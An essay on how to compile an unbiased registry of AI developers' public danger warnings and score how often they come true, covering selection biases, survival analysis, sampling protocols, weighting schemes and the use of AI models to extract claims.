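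Readers also favor alarming news. *Negativity drives online news consumption* examines headlines from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story on its readers. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length increased the click rate by about 2.3%. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found a similar preference in what people share. Neither study is specifically about AI, but both suggest that a compiler who starts with popular articles will find too few reassurances.

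*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets emphasised AI's social, economic and environmental risks more than risks in how people interact with AI. Coverage also varied by country and, in the US, by the outlet's politics. A registry built from a few American newspapers would therefore have a distorted mix of topics.

Fortune (2026) attributes the enormous response to Jacob Coxon's resignation partly to its timing. There was no public backlash against AI when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning in May 2023, and public opposition to data centres barely existed when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later. If Fortune is right, compilers who look for famous warnings will over-represent 2026, and the time windows for many of that year's warnings have not yet closed.

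Search engines also distort the record, because people rarely write down what everyone already believes. In 2015 the research project AI Impacts pointed out in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though probably not because more people believe it. Searching for "too dangerous to release" mostly finds retellings of the GPT-2 announcement. Searching for "failed AI predictions" distorts the record more, because it selects entries by their outcome.

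### Who makes striking predictions

Even a perfect archive of public statements would over-represent people who expect AI to advance quickly, because someone who thinks a danger is five years away has more reason to write about it now than someone who thinks it is 80 years away. Publishers probably also prefer books about nearer dangers.

AI Impacts tried to measure this bias by comparing public predictions of human-level AI with survey answers. People who answer a survey usually agree to take part before they see the questions, so they don't need a striking opinion to be included. The typical date predicted in surveys was later than the typical date in public statements, but AI Impacts put the gap at less than a decade, which it called "a very rough estimate".

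Differences between groups of experts were larger. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts analysed predictions compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, typically expected AGI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and people in the field make most of the predictions. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000.

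This doesn't prove that the insiders were wrong. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists expertise as another explanation, since people close to the work might see progress before others do. It also suggests the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. AI has advanced quickly since AI Impacts did this work, which makes the expertise explanation more plausible.

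Employees of AI developers are a similarly selected group, so a registry of their statements is not a survey of staff opinion. The registry can still accurately measure how often the published warnings came true.

### Findings that developers don't publish

Developers run many tests that outsiders never hear about. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests more fully, asks whether anyone ran evaluations on earlier versions of a model and left them out. It calls this a "file-drawer" risk, after the drawer where researchers leave studies they don't publish. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively and make their systems look good. It proposes outside audits as one partial remedy.

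The best evidence on what developers leave out concerns ordinary social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers' reporting on issues such as bias and environmental impact was sparse, often superficial, and in some areas declining. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped win customers or meet legal requirements. The study excluded biosecurity and similar tests, which developers may treat differently because their safety policies cover them.

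OpenAI has also allegedly withheld warnings on purpose. *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, posted by beSpacific, quotes a Wired report in which four anonymous sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two employees left partly for this reason. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI said it had only broadened the economic research team's scope. If the sources are right, OpenAI's official record contains too few warnings about jobs, but we can't tell from this whether the missing warnings would have come true.

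Withheld results can also distort the hit rate for claims already in the registry. Suppose 20 warnings depend on a developer's own tests, and the tests would confirm 10 and refute 10. The developer publishes 9 of the confirming results, which make its models look powerful, but only 3 of the others. The compilers then exclude the remaining 8 claims and calculate a hit rate of 9/12, or 75%, when the true rate is 50%. A developer that preferred to look safe would lower the rate instead.

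Outside reviews don't necessarily solve this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much evaluators working inside a developer should disclose. In one arrangement, the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to reveal the review's purpose and dates. The registry's compilers would then at least know that a result existed and could count it as missing.

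### The compiler's own stake

Compilers have to decide which borderline statements count as claims, and they often have a reason to prefer a particular answer. They may work for a developer, campaign for regulation, or have publicly mocked the warnings they are now grading. Suppose a registry has 30 clear claims, including 6 hits, and 20 borderline ones, including 10 hits. A compiler who accepts only the borderline hits gets a hit rate of 40% (16 of 40), while one who accepts only the borderline misses gets 15% (6 of 40). Each decision may be defensible, so outsiders would struggle to spot the bias unless the compilers also published the statements they rejected.

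The same motives affect grading. Tetlock described how experts with loyal supporters explain away failures by saying that the event will still happen soon, or that the error was "the right mistake to have made". A sympathetic compiler can use the first excuse to keep a failed claim open after its deadline.

Declaring an interest helps readers judge the result but doesn't remove the bias. Reuel and colleagues disclosed that some of their team had worked on models or evaluations in their study, and said they had applied the same procedure to everything. Fixed sampling rules reduce bias more because they leave the compiler fewer choices.

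### Hits arrive before misses

A claim with a five-year window can come true on any day in those five years, but it can fail only at the end. Suppose developers make 100 such claims on the same day, and 40 of them will come true, eight each year.

| Time since the claims | Hits | Misses | Hit rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 years | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | 40 | 60 | 40% |

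A convincing test could make Amodei's forecast about AI swarms a hit tomorrow, but nobody can mark it a miss before September 2027. The bias is reversed for reassurances, because a promise that nothing will go wrong for five years can fail at any time but can't succeed until the five years are over.

The problem persists if the compilers keep adding claims. If they add 100 similar claims at the start of every year, after ten years they will have recorded 320 hits and 360 misses, a hit rate of 47%, because the newest claims have produced 80 hits and no misses yet.

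The simplest remedy is to score only claims whose windows have closed. Compilers must use the original deadline and leave out claims that come true early until that deadline passes, because counting them sooner would bring the bias back. This rule is easy to check but slow to produce results. A registry started in 2027 couldn't score a new ten-year warning until 2037, so its early results would cover only warnings with short windows.

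Survival analysis uses the open claims as well. Medical researchers developed it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. For each year after a claim, the compilers divide the number of hits in that year by the number of claims still open and under observation at its start. The estimated share of claims that haven't yet come true is then

*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

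where *d* is the number of hits in a year and *n* the number of claims that could still have come true in it.

For example, suppose a registry has 100 five-year claims made two years ago and 100 made one year ago, and each group has eight hits a year. All 200 claims have completed their first year, with 16 hits. Only the older group has completed a second year, which it started with 92 open claims and in which it had 8 hits. The estimated share that hasn't come true after two years is (1 − 16/200) × (1 − 8/92) = 0.84, so 16% come true within two years, which is correct for eight hits a year per 100 claims. Treating every open claim as a miss would give 24/200, or 12%.

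This estimate doesn't extend to the third, fourth and fifth years, which no claim has reached. It also assumes that newer claims resemble older ones, which could be wrong if developers' warnings become bolder as their models improve.

### The same claim many times

Executives repeat themselves, and news stories repeat executives. If a registry has 60 entries in ten groups of six near-copies, it contains much less evidence than 60 separate claims would. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent entries with

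effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of entries, *m* is the size of each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts within a group. A correlation of 1 means all entries in a group get the same verdict, and 0 means their verdicts are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the result is 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 12.

If 24 of the 60 entries are hits, the hit rate is 40%. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points if the entries are independent. If they are correlated enough to carry only as much information as 12 independent entries, the margin is about 28 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 68%.

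Entering repeated claims can shift the hit rate as well as exaggerate its precision. Suppose a developer makes ten different claims and two come true. If its executives mention one of the hits nine more times and the compilers enter every mention, the registry will have 11 hits out of 19, a hit rate of 58% instead of 20%. Speakers have a reason to repeat successful warnings and stop mentioning failed ones.

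Differently worded claims can depend on the same assumption, so removing exact copies doesn't make the entries independent. If AI progress suddenly stalled, forecasts about swarms, biological weapons and lost jobs might all fail together. A repeated claim with a new deadline, however, adds some information.

### Missing reassurances

A list of warnings can't reveal dangers that the developer failed to foresee, which is why the registry needs reassurances too. Suppose a developer has made 100 statements about different possible dangers:

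| | The danger appeared | The danger didn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer warned of it** | 12 | 28 |
| **Developer gave a reassurance** | 9 | 51 |

A registry of warnings would contain only the top row and give a hit rate of 12/40, or 30%. It would miss nine of the 21 dangers that appeared, those the developer had told the public not to expect. Another developer might have the same top row but only one failed reassurance in 60. A reader who saw only the warnings couldn't tell the two developers apart, although the second is far less likely to overlook a danger.

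The bottom row also shows whether the warnings are informative. In this example, dangers appeared after 30% of the warnings and 15% of the reassurances, so a reader should expect twice the risk after a warning as after a reassurance. If 18 of the 60 reassurances had failed, the rate would be 30% in both rows, and readers would learn nothing about the risk from which kind of statement the developer made.

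Reassurances often don't look like predictions, so compilers can easily overlook them. AI Impacts gives the example of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection of predictions that AI Impacts studied included Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no". It also included several forecasts that AI would arrive in 70 years, apparently from a group whose members could choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It left out the other two answers, so the 70-year figure reflected the question more than the group's views. AI Impacts later corrected at least part of this problem.

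The registry will miss some reassurances, because an AI developer that sees no danger in a new ability may not mention the ability at all. AI Impacts gives a similar example, in which ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others may describe a world without it. The compilers can't score a developer's silence as a reassurance, but they can list harms that appeared without any earlier statement from the developer. They can't calculate a hit rate for that list, because nobody can count all the harms that developers never mentioned and that never happened.

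## Which sampling rules guard against cherry-picking?

Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, checked predictions about AI in 2025 and found that most had overestimated its progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026 and concluded the opposite. The periods only partly overlap, and AI advanced faster in 2026, but Taylor and Todd also chose their forecasts very differently.

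Taylor publishes a yearly list of AI predictions and calls it a "convenience sample", meaning the predictions were easy to find. She prefers specific predictions about the near future because she can grade them sooner. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that she graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Taylor acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near term are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

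Todd first scored his own forecasts, starting with an article he published in March 2025 and then the questions he had answered since August 2025 on LEAP, a forecasting panel. Experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and members of the public had answered the same questions, so dull answers counted as much as bold ones. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. He also used a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast.

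The main weakness of Todd's method is that he selected questions largely based on his own participation. Many were about test scores and revenue, which rose faster than people expected. He says most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Gary Marcus made the only correct prediction on Taylor's graded list, that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. But Todd quotes him dismissing as "pure fantasy" a forecast about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. That forecast came true. Someone who read only one of the two articles could think Marcus an excellent forecaster or a terrible one.

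Todd's approach works because a panel asks everyone the same questions. Developers choose what to warn about, so a registry's compilers can't copy his approach. But they can collect everything a developer published in a particular place.

### Taking everything from a fixed source

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten forecasts for the next 12 months, which its authors grade in the next edition. Of the 78 forecasts published since 2018, they have graded 69 and nine are still open, so readers can confirm that none is missing. The authors also say they never edit a forecast's wording after publication.

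Of the 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were "partials" and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partials count as failures, 57% if they earn half credit and 59% if they are left out. The ten forecasts made in 2025 had two hits, five partials and three misses, so the corresponding rates are 20%, 45% and 40%. The authors grade their own work and advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". A registry can mostly avoid partials by splitting compound claims into separate entries before anyone knows the outcome.

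Political scientists have used complete lists on a much larger scale to study election promises. They generally count a statement as a pledge if it commits a party to a specific action or outcome and researchers can clearly establish whether it happened, so a promise to cut income tax to 20% qualifies but a promise of a fairer tax system doesn't. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) applied common definitions to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They found that many parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and significantly more likely to than parties that stayed out.

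*Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson) reports that governments in most countries act on a majority of their pledges most of the time, contrary to conventional wisdom. People were apparently misled by their memories of broken promises. Memory could also have misled people about AI warnings, in either direction.

This definition's main weakness is that it excludes vague promises, which may be the ones voters care about. In experiments in the United States, Britain and Denmark, voters treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. A simple count also gives a pledge to rename an agency the same weight as a pledge to end a war.

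### Choosing speakers who aren't famous for being right

Manifestos are convenient because each party publishes one before an election. Developers' claims are scattered, as were the predictions that Arb Research, a small research company, collected from the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he chose these three writers because he vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction" and searched for it online. They were famous for their stories, and Arb used only their nonfiction, so their fame had little to do with whether their predictions came true.

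Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors then helped grade hundreds of these predictions. The table covers predictions with horizons of at least 30 years and shows the correct ones as a share of those that were clearly right or wrong.

| | All | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology and dated |
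|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23/52 (44%) | 11/15 (73%) | 10/21 (48%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Clarke | 129/277 (47%) | 85/167 (51%) | 14/24 (58%) | 6/11 (55%) |
| Heinlein | 19/60 (32%) | 14/34 (41%) | 1/17 (6%) | 0/1 (0%) |

An admirer of Asimov could accurately quote 83% and a critic 44%. Karnofsky published all the figures and the underlying predictions, and Arb offered $5 for each cell it changed in its spreadsheet because of a reader's correction.

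The main weakness is that two-thirds of the writing is missing. Arb used whatever it could get in digital form, and digitised works may not be typical. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Finally, the graders judged difficulty after the fact, and someone who has used a smartphone may struggle to say how surprising the idea was in 1964.

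Karnofsky had a stake in the result, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics often reply that futurists are usually wrong. He admits that he looked briefly at the three writers' predictions before commissioning the study, but denies checking other people's predictions in the same way and discarding the results. Readers wouldn't have to take his word for this if he had published the names before looking.

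Dan Luu took his predictors from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and came to a much more negative view of their record. That list was also chosen independently of his verdicts, but it contains people who are famous for making predictions, and those who make bold predictions may be more likely to become famous. Both results could be right about the people they cover. Similarly, a registry of statements by AI executives would be of little use for judging the accuracy of system cards.

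The time horizon also matters. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Roughly as many of the predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but among those about 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The compilers of a registry should therefore report claims with short and long time horizons separately.

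### Excluding claims and correcting for wrong assumptions

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published their selection criteria along with the results. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected global temperatures for at least two points in time and gave the future carbon dioxide levels they assumed. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They left the panel's fourth report out of the main analysis because ten years was too short a period to judge it, but included it in the supplementary results.

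Of the 17 projections, ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four predicted too much and three too little. A model can fail this test even if its physics is right, because its authors also have to guess how much carbon dioxide people will emit. The researchers therefore also compared the warming with the change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap:

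implied warming = 3.7 × temperature change / change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.85, but the world warmed by 0.7°C from a forcing of 1.44. The projection was 0.2°C too high, but the model's physics was fine, because both pairs of figures imply about 1.8°C of warming for a doubling.

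With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed now passed, but one from 1970 that had passed now failed, so the correction wasn't simply a way to excuse errors. But according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, it is "not totally obvious" how to make the correction, because different kinds of forcing have different effects and nobody knows their real values exactly.

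Corrections are riskier for danger claims because no equation links, for example, the growth of computing power to the damage that AI causes. Someone could excuse almost any failed warning by finding a wrong assumption behind it. The compilers should correct only for assumptions that the speaker stated in the claim, using a method they wrote down in advance, and publish the uncorrected result first.

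If an AI developer publishes several scenarios, the compilers should record which one it considers most likely. Otherwise, the developer could later point to whichever came closest. In the climate study, three of the 17 projections came from a single 1988 NASA paper, one each for high, medium and low emissions. Its authors called the medium scenario "perhaps the most plausible".

Hansen and Tickner's study of alleged false alarms is closer to the subject of AI warnings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they looked for cases in which a government had regulated a health or environmental risk that turned out not to exist. They searched for terms such as "false alarms" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 alleged cases. Most came from a handful of books and articles.

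After reviewing the science, they accepted only four cases as real false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks, and the evidence on another third to be still unsettled. They also rejected alarms that hadn't led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but in a registry of warnings the vaccine scare would count as a miss.

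Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had already called false alarms, so they measured how many of those accusations held up. Their sample can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. To find out how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary, they would have needed to sample from all precautionary rules.

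They also applied uneven standards of evidence, accepting a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied to an earlier journal article on the same 88 cases, arguing that the article labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, this could explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The chapter lists all 88 cases, so readers can at least dispute individual decisions. Compilers of a danger-claim registry should require equally strong evidence for a hit and a miss.

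### Does such a registry already exist?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to maintain a public, prospective registry limited to AI developers' danger claims, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. Several projects come fairly close.

The AI Forecast Ledger lists "the loudest public predictions" about AI in general, so its entries are selected by fame. On 4 September 2026 it had 11 entries. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true. The closest to a danger claim was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.

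The AI Forecast Ledger had 12 entries on 15 August. Three weeks later, one of them, an open forecast about AI agents earning revenue, was no longer on the list. There may be a good reason for this, but one entry matters in such a short list.

Inhumain, a small website, has published inclusion rules for its *AI Prediction Scorecard*. A prediction must come from a specific individual, be verifiable and have an explicit or strongly implied deadline. The site lists unfalsifiable predictions but doesn't score them, which is good practice. But requiring a specific individual would exclude many of the official documents that a registry of developers' claims needs most, because companies publish them without a named author.

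A survey by the forecasting group Sage also resembles a registry. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence used it on 13 December 2024 to record predictions about the end of 2025. Four of the questions concerned the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk scores than it had for its o1-preview model. The forecasts were made in advance and concerned dangerous abilities, but outsiders made them, so they test the outsiders' judgement rather than OpenAI's.

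### A protocol

Before collecting anything, the compilers should publish a sampling frame, the full set of places and dates from which they will draw entries. A frame such as "statements by leading AI companies" is too loose, because someone can later decide that a particular podcast doesn't count. A usable frame lists the developers, web addresses, social media accounts, and exact start and end dates. It also includes the method for finding interviews, such as running the same search on the first day of every month.

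The registry's compilers should publish the inclusion rules at the same time, after testing them on documents from outside the frame. If a rule proves unworkable, they can change it, but they should apply the new version to every document again and report how the results differ. They should also say in advance which result is the main one. Otherwise they could calculate ten hit rates and emphasize the most striking.

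If a channel is small, the compilers should read all of it. If it is large, they can read a random sample of its documents in full. They should first publish a numbered list of all the documents, then choose among them using random numbers they can't control, such as the next day's national lottery results. If they picked the random numbers privately, they could keep trying until they got a sample they liked.

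Coders should log every document they read, even if it contains no claims. When they reject a statement that looks like a danger claim, they should record its wording and the rule that excluded it. Outsiders can then check whether the coders treated similar statements alike, which is almost impossible if the log gives only "not relevant" as the reason.

The people who select the claims shouldn't know how they turned out. This is automatic for claims recorded before their outcomes are known. For old claims, the compilers can remove names and dates, mix the documents with others and give them to coders who don't follow AI. This won't work for the claims about GPT-2, which many coders would recognise, so the compilers should ask the coders afterwards which claims they recognised and calculate the results without those. Different people should grade whether the claims came true.

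Critics and defenders of AI developers should both be able to nominate claims, because they may know of statements in obscure places. But nominations depend heavily on who responds. For an earlier European Environment Agency report, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner later found 88 alleged cases by searching the literature.

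Nominated claims belong on a separate list that records who proposed them, but they can help check the main sample. Suppose outsiders nominate 50 claims from a channel the compilers were supposed to read completely, and 25 are hits and 25 are misses. If the compilers had already found 24 of the hits but only 16 of the misses, hits were 1.5 times as likely as misses to enter the registry. This ratio determines how far selection distorts the hit rate. The estimate is rough because people nominate claims they remember, which may also be easier for the compilers to find.

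The compilers should then report the results under several inclusion rules, as Karnofsky did for Arb's study. They might give one hit rate for claims with an explicit deadline and another that also includes claims whose deadline a coder inferred. If the rate is about 30% under every reasonable rule, critics will struggle to attribute it to the choice of claims. If it ranges from 20% to 60%, readers should know that before they quote any single figure.

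### A small case: three developers, five channels, one year

Suppose the compilers follow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind throughout 2027. They read all the official safety documents and government submissions, and sample the rest. By the end of 2028 they have the following results, all of them invented:

| Channel | Documents | Share read | Claims found | Resolved | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
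| Safety policies and system cards | 50 | All | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Testimony and submissions to governments | 30 | All | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Company blog posts | 600 | 1 in 4 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Executives' interviews and essays | 240 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 14 | 3 |
| Staff posts on X | 20,000 | 1 in 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20,920** | | **150** | **40** | **12** |

The compilers read 750 documents and found 150 claims, but could give a verdict on only 40. Of the rest, 60 were too vague to test, 45 had time windows that were still open, and the compilers voided five.

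The hit rate is 12/40, or 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of resolved claims and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 40, it runs from about 18% to 45%. The warnings might come true less than a fifth of the time or nearly half the time, so a year of work leaves room for both sides of the 2026 dispute. The interval would be wider still if several claims depended on the same event.

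More claims help, but slowly:

| Resolved claims | Hits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 18–45% |
| 160 | 48 | 23–38% |
| 400 | 120 | 26–35% |

Compilers need about four times as many claims to halve the width of the interval. One of the five settled forecasts on the AI Forecast Ledger was a hit, which gives an interval of about 4% to 62% for the hit rate. That interval doesn't account for how the forecasts were chosen.

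Comparing developers is harder still. If each of the three has about 13 resolved claims, a developer with four hits has a rate of 31% and an interval from 13% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true hit rates of 30% and 45% with a standard test, the compilers would need about 160 resolved claims from each developer. At the pace in this example, that would take around 12 years. Adding channels could shorten this, but a ranking after the first year would mostly reflect chance.

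The total also mixes channels that the compilers sampled at different rates. A claim from a safety policy represents only itself, while a claim from a staff post represents about 50 similar ones. To estimate the hit rate for the whole frame, the compilers have to multiply each result by the number of claims it represents. The 12 hits then become 6 + 1 + 8 + 6 + 0 = 21, the 40 resolved claims become 12 + 4 + 32 + 28 + 100 = 176, and the estimated hit rate falls from 30% to 12%.

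The 12% estimate is very fragile because two staff posts account for 100 of the 176. If one of those two had been a hit, the estimate would be 71/176, or 40%. The compilers could read more staff posts or leave them out of the combined estimate, but they should decide which before seeing any verdicts. Until then, the separate rates for each channel are safer.

### Would the important claims get lost?

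One objection to covering every claim is that a few matter far more than the rest. A developer might be right about dozens of minor software flaws and wrong about a pandemic, and a simple hit rate would make it look reliable. Taylor's selective list at least draws attention to predictions that people care about. It includes Miles Brundage's warning, made after he left OpenAI, that AI capable of causing hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage would probably arrive in 2025. Taylor graded it "likely false", though a lack of visible disasters is only weak evidence that the capability doesn't exist.

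The compilers can answer this objection by giving important claims more weight, provided they fix the weights in advance. Suppose that 36 of the 40 resolved claims are about lesser harms and include all 12 hits, while the other four are about disasters and all failed. If each disaster claim counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted hit rate is

12 / (36 + 4 × 10) = 12/76 ≈ 16%

The figure is 30% with equal weights and would be 3% with a weight of 100. Someone who chose the weight after seeing the verdicts could get almost any figure in between.

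In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with the scenario they had helped to write. When they averaged over categories of predictions, progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. When they gave every prediction equal weight, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They considered the second method worse but reported both, so readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

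Weighting also makes the result less certain, because a few claims dominate it. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted claims by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. In the example with a weight of ten, that gives 76² / (36 × 1² + 4 × 10²) = 5,776/436, or about 13. The 40 verdicts would therefore provide only about as much information as 13 equally weighted ones.

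Sampling weights should depend on the harm a claim describes, not on how much attention it received, because weighting by press coverage would bring back the bias towards famous warnings. The weights also can't be proportional to the number of deaths, because a claim about the extinction of eight billion people would then weigh as much as eight million claims about disasters that kill a thousand people each, and would dominate the registry.

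A few broad steps would work better. For example, a claim could have a weight of 1 if the harm falls below California's reporting threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It could have a weight of 3 above that threshold and 10 above 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. On this scale, Amodei's warning about a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would have a weight of 3. These numbers are debatable, so the compilers should publish the unweighted rate too.

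The compilers should also list the disaster claims separately, so readers can find them without relying on weights. This list will be short for years. If all four disaster claims fail, as in the example, the Wilson interval for the underlying hit rate still runs from zero to 49%, so readers will learn more from the individual entries than from the percentage.

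## Can AI models find and code the statements?

In the invented example of three developers and five channels, the compilers read only one in 50 of the staff posts on X, which made the estimated hit rate very fragile. Reading all 20,000 posts would fix this, but at a minute each, it would take one person more than eight weeks, and two coders should read everything separately. According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Arb Research's study of three science fiction writers took about eight person-weeks. Five of those weeks were spent collecting the texts, a task that AI speeds up only a little.

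AI models could do much of the rest of the work in six steps:

1. A program archives every document in the sampling frame and transcribes the recordings.
2. A model reads each document and returns every possible danger claim or reassurance as an exact quotation.
3. A model groups repetitions of the same claim.
4. A model suggests the source class, kind of claim, condition and window.
5. A model drafts resolution criteria, which a person edits and approves.
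6. People check a random sample of the results, including documents in which the model found nothing.

Nobody seems to have built all six steps for developers' danger claims, but researchers have tried most of them on other material. For the fifth, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically. A registry's criteria also have to match what a particular speaker said.

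### What the models have managed so far

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. Their study, first posted in December 2025, now covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic each summarised what a guest had said about AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 merged the two summaries. Models from the same three developers then extracted the guest's conclusions and the reasoning behind them.

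Two doctoral students checked the results for 30 of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In June 2026, they checked a newer version on the same summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But they worked from the AI-written summaries rather than the recordings, so they couldn't have noticed a warning that the summaries left out.

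The guests include Sam Altman, but also many people who have never worked for an AI developer, and the researchers were collecting arguments rather than forecasts with deadlines. However, speakers stated 95% of their forecasts explicitly, which is encouraging for a registry, whereas the models had to infer about a third of the causal claims.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, searched 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies for words related to AI and saved the original text around each match, which gave them 24,189 passages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage by whether it described the company's use of AI, a risk, a supplier or a harm that had already happened. In a second round, it sorted the risks into ten categories and rated how specific they were.

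One person read 474 passages to test the model's labels. The model found 97% of the passages about risk (recall), and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were about risk (precision). It did much worse at sorting them into the ten categories. On average, the model and the person agreed on only about a third of the categories that either of them chose. The researchers think this is partly because the model added valid categories that the person had left out.

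The recall figure is probably too high. The researchers reconsidered a label only if the person and the model disagreed, so any mistakes they shared remained. Passages without a keyword never reached the model, so they don't count as missed. The model labelled 40 test passages as past harms, and all 40 labels were wrong. The researchers therefore read every passage with that label in the whole collection and found five real incidents. A registry's compilers should likewise read every passage given a rare but important label, such as a claim about mass deaths.

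Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and only 4.3% of their 2025 reports described an AI risk in substantive detail. The project is most useful to a registry as an example of openness. Jaworski and Sutton released their code, instructions to the model, labelled passages and test set, so anyone can look for mistakes.

Spicer, who works at Sage, tried to automate finding and grading predictions, using two older OpenAI models on a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. Across runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions, even on settings meant to make it consistent. o1 found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Because the sample is only 14 predictions, o1 could plausibly find anywhere from 45% to 88% of the predictions in similar articles. Today's models would probably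 do better.

Spicer also submitted a different Asimov article, and OpenAI's system often returned a content-filter error, even after he had removed references to "thermonuclear war". He suspected that the cause was a lawsuit by the newspaper that had published the article. But a filter that did block texts about biological weapons or hacking would remove some of the most serious warnings from the registry. The compilers should log every refusal and read those documents themselves.

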